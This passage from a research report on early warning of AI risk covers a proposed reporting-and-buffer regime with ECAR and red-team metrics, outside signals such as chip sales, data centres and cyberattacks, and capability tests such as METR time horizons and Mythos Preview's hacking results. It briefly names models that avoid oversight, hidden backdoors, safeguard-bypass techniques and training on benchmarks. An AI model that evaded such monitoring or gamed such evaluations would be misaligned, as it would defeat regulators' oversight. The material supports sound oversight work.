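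*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act uses systemic risk as a stand-in for uncertainty. Financial crises are well documented, whereas the risks of general-purpose AI are speculative and diffuse, and many arise from a model's effects on society. Carey is right about the difference, but better drafting would only partly remove it. Legislators could have described how failures spread, but they had no history of AI crises to check the description against.

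### Mehta's early-warning system

Mehta accepts most of these differences but still proposes a macroprudential system. It would cover models that developers use internally, since these are often the most capable and the least regulated. It would begin as a voluntary pilot and could later become law.

One half of it is a reporting system. Company staff, contracted testers, independent researchers and government evaluators would send structured reports to a government clearinghouse. They would report four kinds of finding:

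- dangerous capabilities, for example in hacking or biology;
- signs that a model is acquiring resources or avoiding oversight;
- security breaches, such as the theft of a model;
- failures of alignment, such as a hidden backdoor.

Each report would also describe the evidence, where the company uses the model and the state of its security. The clearinghouse would rank reports by severity and pass them to working groups on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group would have agreed in advance on what to do, such as isolating a network or revoking access. This would address the problem at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors had findings but no deadline for acting on them.

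The clearinghouse would also look for patterns across companies and send an alert if, for example, the same technique for bypassing safeguards worked on two companies' models within one reporting period. No single company could see this pattern, just as no dealer could see all of Archegos's swaps. For the United States, Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, receive the reports and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate them. Neither agency can currently require companies to report.

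This half of the proposal is easier to defend, because a report that somebody has stolen a model is useful even if nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

### Which of two models is more dangerous?

The other half consists of safety buffers, which Mehta models on bank capital. Banks need more capital for riskier assets, and developers would need more testing, tighter access and slower deployment for riskier models. Three metrics would determine how much. The main one, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

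ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the sector, and R is its reach relative to the most widely deployed model. Both A and R range from 0 to 1. Two invented models show how the formula works.

| Model | C (operations) | A | R | ECAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful research model, used by a developer's own staff | 10^27 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 4 × 10^25 |
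| Weaker assistant, used everywhere | 10^26 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 × 10^25 |

The assistant scores 25 percent higher with a tenth of the compute and less autonomy. (Mehta's first phase would leave out its public use, so the comparison tests the formula as it would work after the planned extension to released models.)

For shared dependence, this ranking is right. A faulty update to the assistant would disrupt all its users at once, while a fault in the research model would at first affect only its developer. The formula also agrees with a study Kutterer describes, conducted for the European Commission, on disinformation. It found that more dangerous content needs a smaller audience to become a systemic risk.

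The ranking is probably wrong for theft, cyberattacks or AI research acceleration. Thieves who copied the research model could use it against people who had never heard of it. Mehta defines reach as the share of users and systems that a misaligned model could affect, which might include systems it broke into. But Mehta's worked example counts only the staff who use the model and the software pipeline its operators have connected to it. The formula also assumes that ten times the compute means ten times the danger, but one model may be able to guide a novice through making a weapon when a slightly weaker one cannot.

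The ranking is also sensitive to small changes in reach. If the research model's reach were 0.0625 instead of 0.05, the two scores would be equal. Mehta proposes a minimum reach for very capable models, so that an isolated one does not count as harmless, but gives no figure. A minimum of 0.1 would raise the research model's score to 8 × 10^25 and put it well ahead. Whoever set the minimum would therefore decide which model ranked first. A government would do better to report capability and reach separately than to combine them in a score where one can offset the other.

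### Testing, robustness and the cost of secrecy

The second metric, Cumulative Red-Team Hours, counts the hours experts have spent trying to make a model misbehave, weighted by each tester's independence and access to the model. Full access to the model's internals has a weight of 1, and access through a public interface has a weight of 0.2. The third metric, the Alignment Robustness Score, measures how consistently a model behaves safely under hostile prompts and on long tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

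Mehta applies all three to a hypothetical research agent with 3 × 10^26 operations of compute, autonomy of 0.70 and reach of 0.15. Its ECAR is about 3.2 × 10^25, below the top tier's threshold of 5 × 10^25. But the developer has disclosed little about the tools the agent can use, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. The regulator uses these upper values, which give an ECAR of about 6.4 × 10^25 and put the agent in the top tier. This is a good rule because a company that reveals less faces stricter controls.

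The agent fails the other two tests. Its testers have spent 1,680 hours on it, but these count as 588 after weighting, below the minimum of 1,000. Its robustness score is 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. The developer must cut the agent off from most outside systems, stop adding users or tools, and commission an independent evaluation.

All these figures are illustrative. The weights also leave a loophole. Each hour of testing by in-house staff with full access counts as 0.3 hours, so about 3,300 hours of in-house testing, roughly a year's work for two people, would meet the minimum without any outside testers. A separate minimum for hours of independent testing would close the loophole.

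### An index of capability surges

For the sector as a whole, Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index as the counterpart of the credit-to-GDP gap. It would track how fast the combined ECAR of the most important developers is rising, over weeks to a few quarters. The regulator would also consider how AI agents perform on standard tests and whether any model has crossed a preset danger threshold. When the index rises, requirements would tighten for everyone. The regulator could depart from the index but would have to explain why publicly, much as bank regulators do with the credit-to-GDP gap.

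The index has a flaw that Mehta does not discuss. It measures autonomy and reach relative to the sector's leader, so if every model became twice as autonomous, neither the A values nor the combined ECAR would change. Detecting the increase would then depend on the index's supplementary tests. The credit-to-GDP gap and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk have a similar weakness, because their benchmarks also move.

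Mehta would also relax the controls when progress slows, partly because such a system is more likely to survive politically. The banking analogy is misleading here because debt may fall after a boom, but a model that can break into power grids can still do so when progress slows. The requirements based on each model's own score would therefore have to stay in place.

### What could go wrong

Mehta lists seven ways in which the system could fail.

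| Failure | How it would happen | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory capture | Companies lobby, hire former officials and shape the rules | Waiting periods for officials, disclosure of private meetings, technical experts inside the regulator |
| Abuse by the state | Officials use safety reports for surveillance or to coerce companies | Legal limits on the use of data, judicial review, expiry dates |
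| Protection of large companies | Only they can afford to comply | Lighter duties for small developers, free compliance tools, grants |
| Gaps between countries | Developers go where rules are weaker | Common minimum standards, export controls |
| Hidden development | Strict rules slow useful research or drive it underground | Cost-benefit reviews, rules only for frontier projects and key compute suppliers |
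| Racing ahead of the rules | Companies hurry past a milestone or conceal progress | Gradual tightening, audits, penalties for false reports |
| Gaming the metrics | Companies improve their scores but not their safety | Standard scoring tables, outside audits |

Mehta considers gaming the most structurally important problem. Banks that calculate their own risk weights have an incentive to choose flattering assumptions, so the latest Basel rules stop a bank's own figure from falling below 72.5 percent of the standard calculation. Mehta wants AI developers to publish both their own ECAR and a standard one, so that outsiders can see the difference. This remedy is sensible, but bank regulators could use decades of data on actual losses to set their floor, and AI regulators have no such data.

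Mehta also acknowledges the objection that the metrics are estimates built on estimates and could give false assurance, and replies that they are a starting point for pilot exercises, in which regulators would calibrate them or find that they fail. Such exercises can show whether a report reaches the right people in time, but they can hardly show whether a score of 5 × 10^25 indicates twice as much danger as a score half that size.

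Calling Mehta's controls a "buffer" also overstates what they do. A bank's capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, and a central bank can lend in an emergency. Mehta's controls make harm less likely but do not absorb any that occurs, and Mehta acknowledges that no lender of last resort exists for a misaligned system that has spread. Mendonca and Baily propose something closer to a real buffer. They would require important AI suppliers to have spare capacity and their customers to be able to switch suppliers, so that a hospital could keep working if its usual model failed. This would help during an outage but not if a model were stolen.

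## Which signs of growing AI risk are visible from outside the companies?

A government with no power to question AI developers could learn a good deal from company accounts, satellite photographs, breach reports and share prices. Some of these sources track AI's inputs, such as chips and electricity, and others track its effects, such as attacks and accidents. Inputs tend to change before effects do. Outsiders can often measure inputs to within a factor of two, but those measurements are a poor guide to how dangerous the resulting models are.

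### Chips

A handful of companies design most of the specialised chips that AI developers use to train and run their models. These companies do not consistently publish how many chips they sell. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates the numbers from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press.

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter. To estimate how many chips it sold, Epoch AI uses the company's comments to investors to split that revenue among chip models, then divides each part by an estimated price. Suppose $10 billion came from Blackwell chips, which Nvidia began shipping in late 2024. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the chip data puts the price of the main version at $33,000 to $42,000, so Nvidia would have sold about 238,000 to 303,000 of them.

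Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later disclosed that the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 2.54 million, about 15 percent too few. For the older Hopper chips, it gave 4.3 million, against a disclosed 4 million. The Hopper result is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted its price assumptions partly in response to the same disclosure. In most of the model's 90 percent intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. The estimates are most certain for Nvidia and least certain for Amazon, which makes chips for its own data centres.

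The figures are quarterly and can miss the newest chips. By late October 2026 Nvidia was shipping its next generation, Rubin, but its latest accounts ended in July and contained no Rubin sales, as Epoch AI noted. Delivered chips also take time to install.

It takes longer still to find out who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, published in September 2026, gives estimates for the previous December. OpenAI had computing power equivalent to between 1.3 million and 2.2 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip, and Google DeepMind had the equivalent of between 1.0 million and 2.5 million, so outsiders could not tell which had more. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, so these estimates were badly out of date when they were published.

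Chip sales are a rough guide to frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips in May 2026 and that the leading developers did not use most of them, so a jump in sales may come from other customers. Computing power can also understate progress. Epoch AI estimates in its *Data Insights* that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

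### Data centres and power

An AI data centre is hard to hide. Its chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands outside, in rows of fans that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, permits and images of cleared land. Its analysts then identify the cooling units, count the fans and estimate how much electricity the computers can use:

computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

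Suppose analysts estimate that a data centre's computing equipment draws 100 megawatts, after allowing for heat from lighting and power supplies. If each chip draws 1.2 kilowatts, and the servers and networks around it add about 74 percent, the site could hold about 48,000 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres, 80 percent of the power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For this site, that gives a range of 34,000 to 67,000 chips, provided the analysts have guessed the chip model correctly.

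Analysts used seven cooling towers at a Google site in Omaha to produce an estimate of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook one kind of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Missing sites are a bigger source of error. Epoch AI's database contains 99 sites, mostly American, which together can draw 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. On 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. Across that range, the missing sites would have from about a quarter of the known sites' capacity to more than twice as much.

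Data center construction is the earliest outside signal. Large data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and permits and requests for grid connections can appear before the buildings do. But companies change their plans, and a developer may ask several utilities for power and build in only one place. Once a site is running, the utility's meters would show its power use almost immediately, but outsiders usually know only its power capacity, and average use is typically 60 to 80 percent of that.

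According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch AI publishes its data on data centres, while the research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar data-centre model to companies. A government could buy the same satellite images, but it would often not know whose models run at a site, because developers rent much of their computing power on secret terms. SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, for example, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user.

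### Training compute

Outsiders who know a few facts about a model can calculate its training compute and compare it with the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. One common formula is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the model trains. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations. A calculation based on the hardware should give the same answer. For instance, 16,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and that average 40 percent of that speed, would perform about 3.6 × 10^25 operations in 65 days.

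When a developer withholds these facts, analysts have to guess them. Epoch AI's *Estimation* sorts the resulting estimates into three grades of confidence, each with its own 90 percent interval. Only an estimate in the highest grade would be precise enough to show whether the model above exceeds the threshold.

| Evidence | Possible error, either way | Range (operations) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
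| The developer has published the main facts | 3 times | 1.2 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Analysts must assume some important details | 10 times | 3.6 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^26 | Unclear |
| Analysts rely mostly on plausible ranges | 31 times | 1.2 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^27 | Unclear |

Epoch AI places OpenAI's GPT-4 in the lowest grade, because its estimate depends on second-hand reports.

Analysts can also use a model's test scores to estimate how much compute it needed. This helps fill gaps in a database, but it can't give early warning because someone must already have built and tested the model.

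### Capacity and danger

A data centre looks much the same from above whether it is serving users or training a model to find software flaws. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between these users and research in 2025. Even the size of the research share would reveal little about the models being trained. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about a tenth went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research.

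More compute does not reliably produce a better model either. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI's Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Compute also has no bearing on whether a model will deceive its operators or refuse to help a criminal.

Growth in computing power is somewhat like growth in credit, which became a useful warning sign only when combined with asset prices. AI analysts have to use their judgement to choose a second indicator to combine with computing power, and capability scores are the obvious candidate.

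### Incidents in the news

Two public collections record harm from AI. Editors compile the AI Incident Database mostly from news stories. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and sort such stories. The monitor also tracks hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm and so are closer to an early warning than records of past harm.

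Both collections depend on what journalists choose to cover. Suppose AI causes 1,000 harmful incidents every year, and the press reports 5 percent of them one year and 10 percent the next. New entries rise from 50 to 100, and a reader might conclude that AI has become twice as dangerous. The press is also more likely to report a famous chatbot's blunder than a faulty benefits system in a small country. Incidents that only the developer knows about do not appear.

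Incident counts also depend on how much people use AI. If incidents double while use triples, the risk per use has fallen by a third, though society suffers more harm in total. Incident databases are useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, and a single entry may reveal a danger nobody had considered, but they are a poor measure of how fast risk is growing.

### Counting cyberattacks

Agencies that hear directly from victims have better figures. Japanese companies must report certain leaks of personal data to the government, and the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) counts the reports that involved unauthorised access. Companies filed 166 of these reports in April 2026, 235 in August and 303 in September. In the first 16 days of October they filed 830, about 52 a day, compared with 10 a day in September. The total for the previous fiscal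 year was 1,256, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). That article appeared on 31 October, so the public could see the jump within about two weeks.

Some of the jump may be double counting, because a contractor and its client may both report the same leak. If hackers break into a payroll firm with 40 clients, the commission could receive 41 reports of one attack. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), a news item from early December, suggests this problem may be growing. The commission also sorts reports by the month in which they arrived, so an October report may concern an earlier break-in. But its figures exclude banks and telecoms companies, which report elsewhere. Reports of leaks affecting more than a million people also rose, from 5 in September to 22 in early October, so trivial reports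 alone cannot explain the increase.

The commission's table contains nothing about AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools. This seems plausible, but the counts alone could not establish it.

Britain has more direct evidence. On 24 November its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, in the blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The attackers used software that lets AI agents search a network for weaknesses and exploit them. Security specialists had designed it to test their own defences. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) adds that these tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but that future ones may be stealthier. If so, defenders might trace fewer attacks to AI even as the number of AI-assisted attacks rises.

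Attack totals can mislead in both directions. The NCSC handled 204 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. That increase came a year before the rise the agency linked to AI agents. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported roughly the same rate in spring 2026, although most of the attacks now came from foreign governments. The total alone would have shown an alarming rise in 2025 and nothing unusual in early 2026.

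Even experts can be late to notice a rise in AI-assisted attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that software makers were fixing record numbers of flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The two statements may be compatible, since the agency found that attackers were exploiting old kinds of weakness. But a minister briefed on 3 November could easily have concluded that the attacks had not started.

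Surveys can count victims who never report an attack. In June and September 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents and detected no increase. This is weak evidence of safety. If a poll of 1,000 people finds that 10 percent have had an incident, a second poll of the same size could easily miss a rise to 12 percent. The September poll also came too early to capture what happened in October, and people may not notice when hackers break into a company that holds their data.

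### The outages of November 2026

Within about a week in November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the Trump administration saw "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, though many people online suspected otherwise.

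Chance produces clusters more often than people expect. Suppose outages of this size happen independently, at an average of two a month. Any given month then has about a 5 percent chance of five or more outages, and a year has about a 48 percent chance of at least one such month. Officials would need a consistent record of past outages to repeat this calculation with real figures. Without one, they cannot tell whether the month was unusual, even if they investigate each failure.

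AI may still have contributed indirectly. It helps researchers and attackers find software flaws, so companies rush to install fixes, and a hurried fix can break something else. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had told organisations months earlier to prepare for a "patch wave", The Record reported. The US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on this kind of patching, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, while Microsoft denied that AI had caused its own outage.

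The official statement therefore doesn't rule out a shared reason why the outages became more likely, even if each had a separate immediate cause. A recession similarly makes unrelated companies more likely to fail. To test this, investigators would have to record whether a security fix caused each outage and, if so, whether AI had found the flaw being fixed. They would also need the same information about earlier years for comparison.

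### Markets, insurers and staff

Share prices react within minutes, but they reflect the profits investors expect, so harm to outsiders affects a company's share price only if investors expect the company to pay for it or lose business. Prices can also be slow to reflect public information about technology. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and a month after DeepSeek released the model R1 was based on.

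Rose and Spiegel found that rising share prices were a useful warning before the 2008 financial crisis. The equivalent for AI would be an investment boom, which is already under way. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five large technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. This may be an early sign of a financial crash, but it has little bearing on whether a model can help make a weapon. A crash might even slow AI development.

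Insurers have a stronger reason to think about accidents, because they pay for them. In late 2025 several American insurers, including AIG, asked regulators for permission to exclude some AI-related claims from their policies. The request mainly concerned lawsuits over businesses' use of AI, so it was hardly a forecast of the attacks of autumn 2026. An exclusion also removes a source of information, since a risk that nobody will insure has no premium to watch. Where cover exists, insurers base premiums largely on past claims and usually change them at the annual renewal.

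Securities filings are useful mainly for their financial figures. The best chip estimates, for example, rely on Nvidia's accounts. The risk sections are less helpful because lawyers have good reason to list every conceivable danger, so a new one rarely stands out. The annual reports of the US Financial Stability Oversight Council have the same weakness.

Employees know things that investors do not. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter warning that AI companies held important information about risks and had only weak obligations to share it. Like Rajan's 2005 speech, the letter identified a real weakness but gave no date, so a government could not have used it to decide when to act. Staff may also face legal or financial pressure to keep quiet, so a lack of warnings from them does not show that the risk is low.

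Clear cases of share prices or insurance terms moving before harm from AI are hard to find. Public warnings have come before the harm at least once. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The rise that the NCSC later described began in September. But one case doesn't show how often such warnings are right, and nobody has kept a list of the warnings about AI that were not followed by harm.

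### Which signals come first?

The table orders the signals by when they move in relation to harm. The delay is how long outsiders wait for the information.

| Signal | Who has the data | Delay | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre construction | Permit offices, utilities, satellite companies, Epoch AI | Weeks to months | Leads, often by more than a year |
| Chip sales | Chip companies, with estimates by Epoch AI | One quarter or more | Leads, probably by months |
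| Warnings by staff and officials | Developers' employees, security agencies | None once public | Sometimes leads, rarely with a date |
| Training compute | Developers, with estimates by Epoch AI | Usually until after release | Leads in principle, often too late in practice |
| Breach reports and traces of AI tools | Regulators, security agencies | Weeks to months | Coincides |
| Major outages | The companies affected | Hours, but months for the cause | Coincides |
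| Share prices | Public | None | Usually lags |
| AI incident databases | Editors, the OECD | Days to years | Lags |
| Insurance terms | Insurers | Up to a year | Usually lags |

The earliest signals are also the least specific. Data center construction can show a year ahead that somebody will have much more computing power, but not what they will do with it. Breach reports describe actual damage, but by then the attackers have the tools. A signal that appears only as the harm occurs is still useful when misuse grows gradually, because a government that notices a rise in October can help potential victims in November. It is much less useful against a single catastrophic event, such as the release of a dangerous model that anyone can copy.

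Governments can still use the early signals to decide whom to question. A half-built data centre gives officials perhaps a year to find out who will use it and what security it will have, provided they have the legal power to ask.

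## Do tests of AI models give early warning?

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, which chip counts and satellite photographs cannot show. It needs a finished or nearly finished model, so it gives less notice than spotting a half-built data centre. In 2026 public tests tracked the general pace of progress well but gave the public almost no notice of the year's most alarming jump, which was in models' hacking ability.

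### From a set of tasks to a threshold

Testers first choose tasks that represent a danger. For hacking, they may build a simulated company network with several computers and a chain of weaknesses. They connect the model to software that lets it run commands and read the results. They limit how much text the model can generate and give it several attempts. A program or a human judge decides whether each attempt succeeded. The testers then compare the success rate with a threshold. The developer may have promised to restrict access to the model if the rate exceeds that threshold.

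A safety threshold based on how often a model's attacks succeed may be less cautious than it looks, because an attacker can try repeatedly. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed the whole attack on one simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Every other model had failed all ten. A developer that set its threshold at a 50 percent success rate would have judged Mythos Preview safe. But if each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success and failures do not alert the defenders, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

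### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of general progress. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, roughly of this form:

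chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs to complete the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and b equal to 1, the model would complete 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human, not how long the model can work alone. The model usually finishes much faster. Its 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and its chance of solving a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours in the first version of the test, always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed another third.

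| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (Anthropic) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6.5 |

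The results in the first three rows come from a larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. These results predate the correction of a modelling mistake. METR (2026) said the correction lowered recent models' results by up to 20 percent.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper of March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With the January tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, with a 95 percent interval of 107 to 161 days. In November METR published another set, with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days, which is near the fast end of January's interval.

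### When models outgrow the test

A test is most precise when the model passes some tasks and fails others. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If each took exactly eight hours, the curve above implies that a model with a 40-hour horizon would fail about five of them, and a model with a 400-hour horizon would probably fail one or none. Detecting this tenfold difference would then depend on four or five tasks, and a few faulty ones could hide it. Humans had completed only 5 of the 31 under timed conditions, and the other times were estimates.

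This is why METR gave only a lower bound for Mythos Preview and warned in May that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The interval of 8.5 to 55 hours is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but that does not indicate greater precision, because the test had few tasks hard enough for either model. An official could conclude from the interval that Mythos Preview was probably ahead of GPT-5, but could not tell whether it could do a day's work or a week's.

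METR's replacement tasks arrived in November, about six months after the warning. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would have more than tripled in that time. Long tasks are slow to build because someone has to spend days completing each one to measure how long it takes. A participant in the forum discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimated that METR's earlier, incomplete human timings took several researcher-years of work.

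Other testers have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that, without written reasoning, the model scored at least 98 percent on 10 of 37 tests. To get a rough estimate, the testers added ten imaginary tests with longer tasks and assumed the model would score zero on them. They were open about this, but the estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

### How well did the trend predict 2026?

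Extending METR's January trend would have given a good forecast. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in late 2025. With a doubling time of 131 days, the best model a year later would have a horizon of about 37 hours, or 26 to 57 hours across the interval for the doubling time. The reported horizon of about a working week fits that forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then. The older seven-month trend would have predicted only 19 hours.

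Expert judgement was somewhat more cautious. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, when Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering felt much too conservative.

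The estimated doubling time is also more reliable than any single model's estimated horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make a model's horizon 2.3 times too high or too low. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, but the doubling time doesn't change.

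The data are much weaker on whether progress is speeding up, which matters a great deal to a government worried about AI research acceleration. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's own, but could not determine whether growth was steadily exponential or accelerating. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that some tenfold increases in time horizon are harder than others. For AI models, going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A constant doubling time can therefore hide a change in the pace of underlying progress.

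### The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing to help them secure their software. The company said the model was a leap forward both in finding software flaws and in writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence for each claim.

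The evidence on exploits is strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. A government relying on that trend would have expected this level around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

Some sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview. The scores were similar because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners in April, and because several tests were so easy for both models that neither could score much higher. The gap between the models became clear when researchers published harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

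The gain in finding flaws is less certain, because the public tests of that skill had all become too easy. Epoch AI instead looked at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations, which was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, so some of the rise may reflect more searching. A company that searches three times as much code with an equally good tool might record three times as many flaws. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false positives. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false positives and better judged which flaws were serious.

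The direction of progress surprised few specialists. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, notes that models had shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025 and that Opus 4.6 was a notable jump in February 2026. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had tracked these skills since 2023, called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

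The surprise was the size and timing of the jump. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi argued that the jump fit the trend after accounting for the model's greater size, but that the renewed ability to make models bigger was itself effectively a break in the trend. If so, officials could have improved their forecast by tracking computing power alongside test scores, as Greenwood and colleagues did with credit and asset prices.

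Quinn reported that even after testing the model, AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The tests showed that the model had a dangerous skill in simulations, but not how much damage that skill would do outside them.

The amount of warning depended on who needed it. Anthropic knew of the jump before anyone else, and the public learned of it when the company announced the model. Most potential victims then had five months to prepare, because the rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described began in September. A test of the best model may therefore give early warning of what attackers will do once cheaper models catch up. But this is only one case, and the autumn attacks mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, so they may have had little to do with the skill that made Mythos Preview stand out.

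### What a pass or a failure proves

A model that breaks into a test network without cheating has shown that it can. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have had poor tools, unclear instructions or too small a budget. When METR moved the same tasks to different testing software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Much of these changes was probably noise, but o3 scored significantly worse on the new software.

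The choice of tasks mattered more. METR's January changes raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent. The same GPT-5 model would have been below a three-hour legal threshold in December and above it in January.

Tests can also make models look more useful than they are. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards success and works best on tasks where a program can check the answer. Most capability tests consist of such tasks. A developer may also train directly on published tests or on material that resembles them. METR keeps some tasks private to prevent this, but a model trained on thousands of similar problems will still have an advantage.

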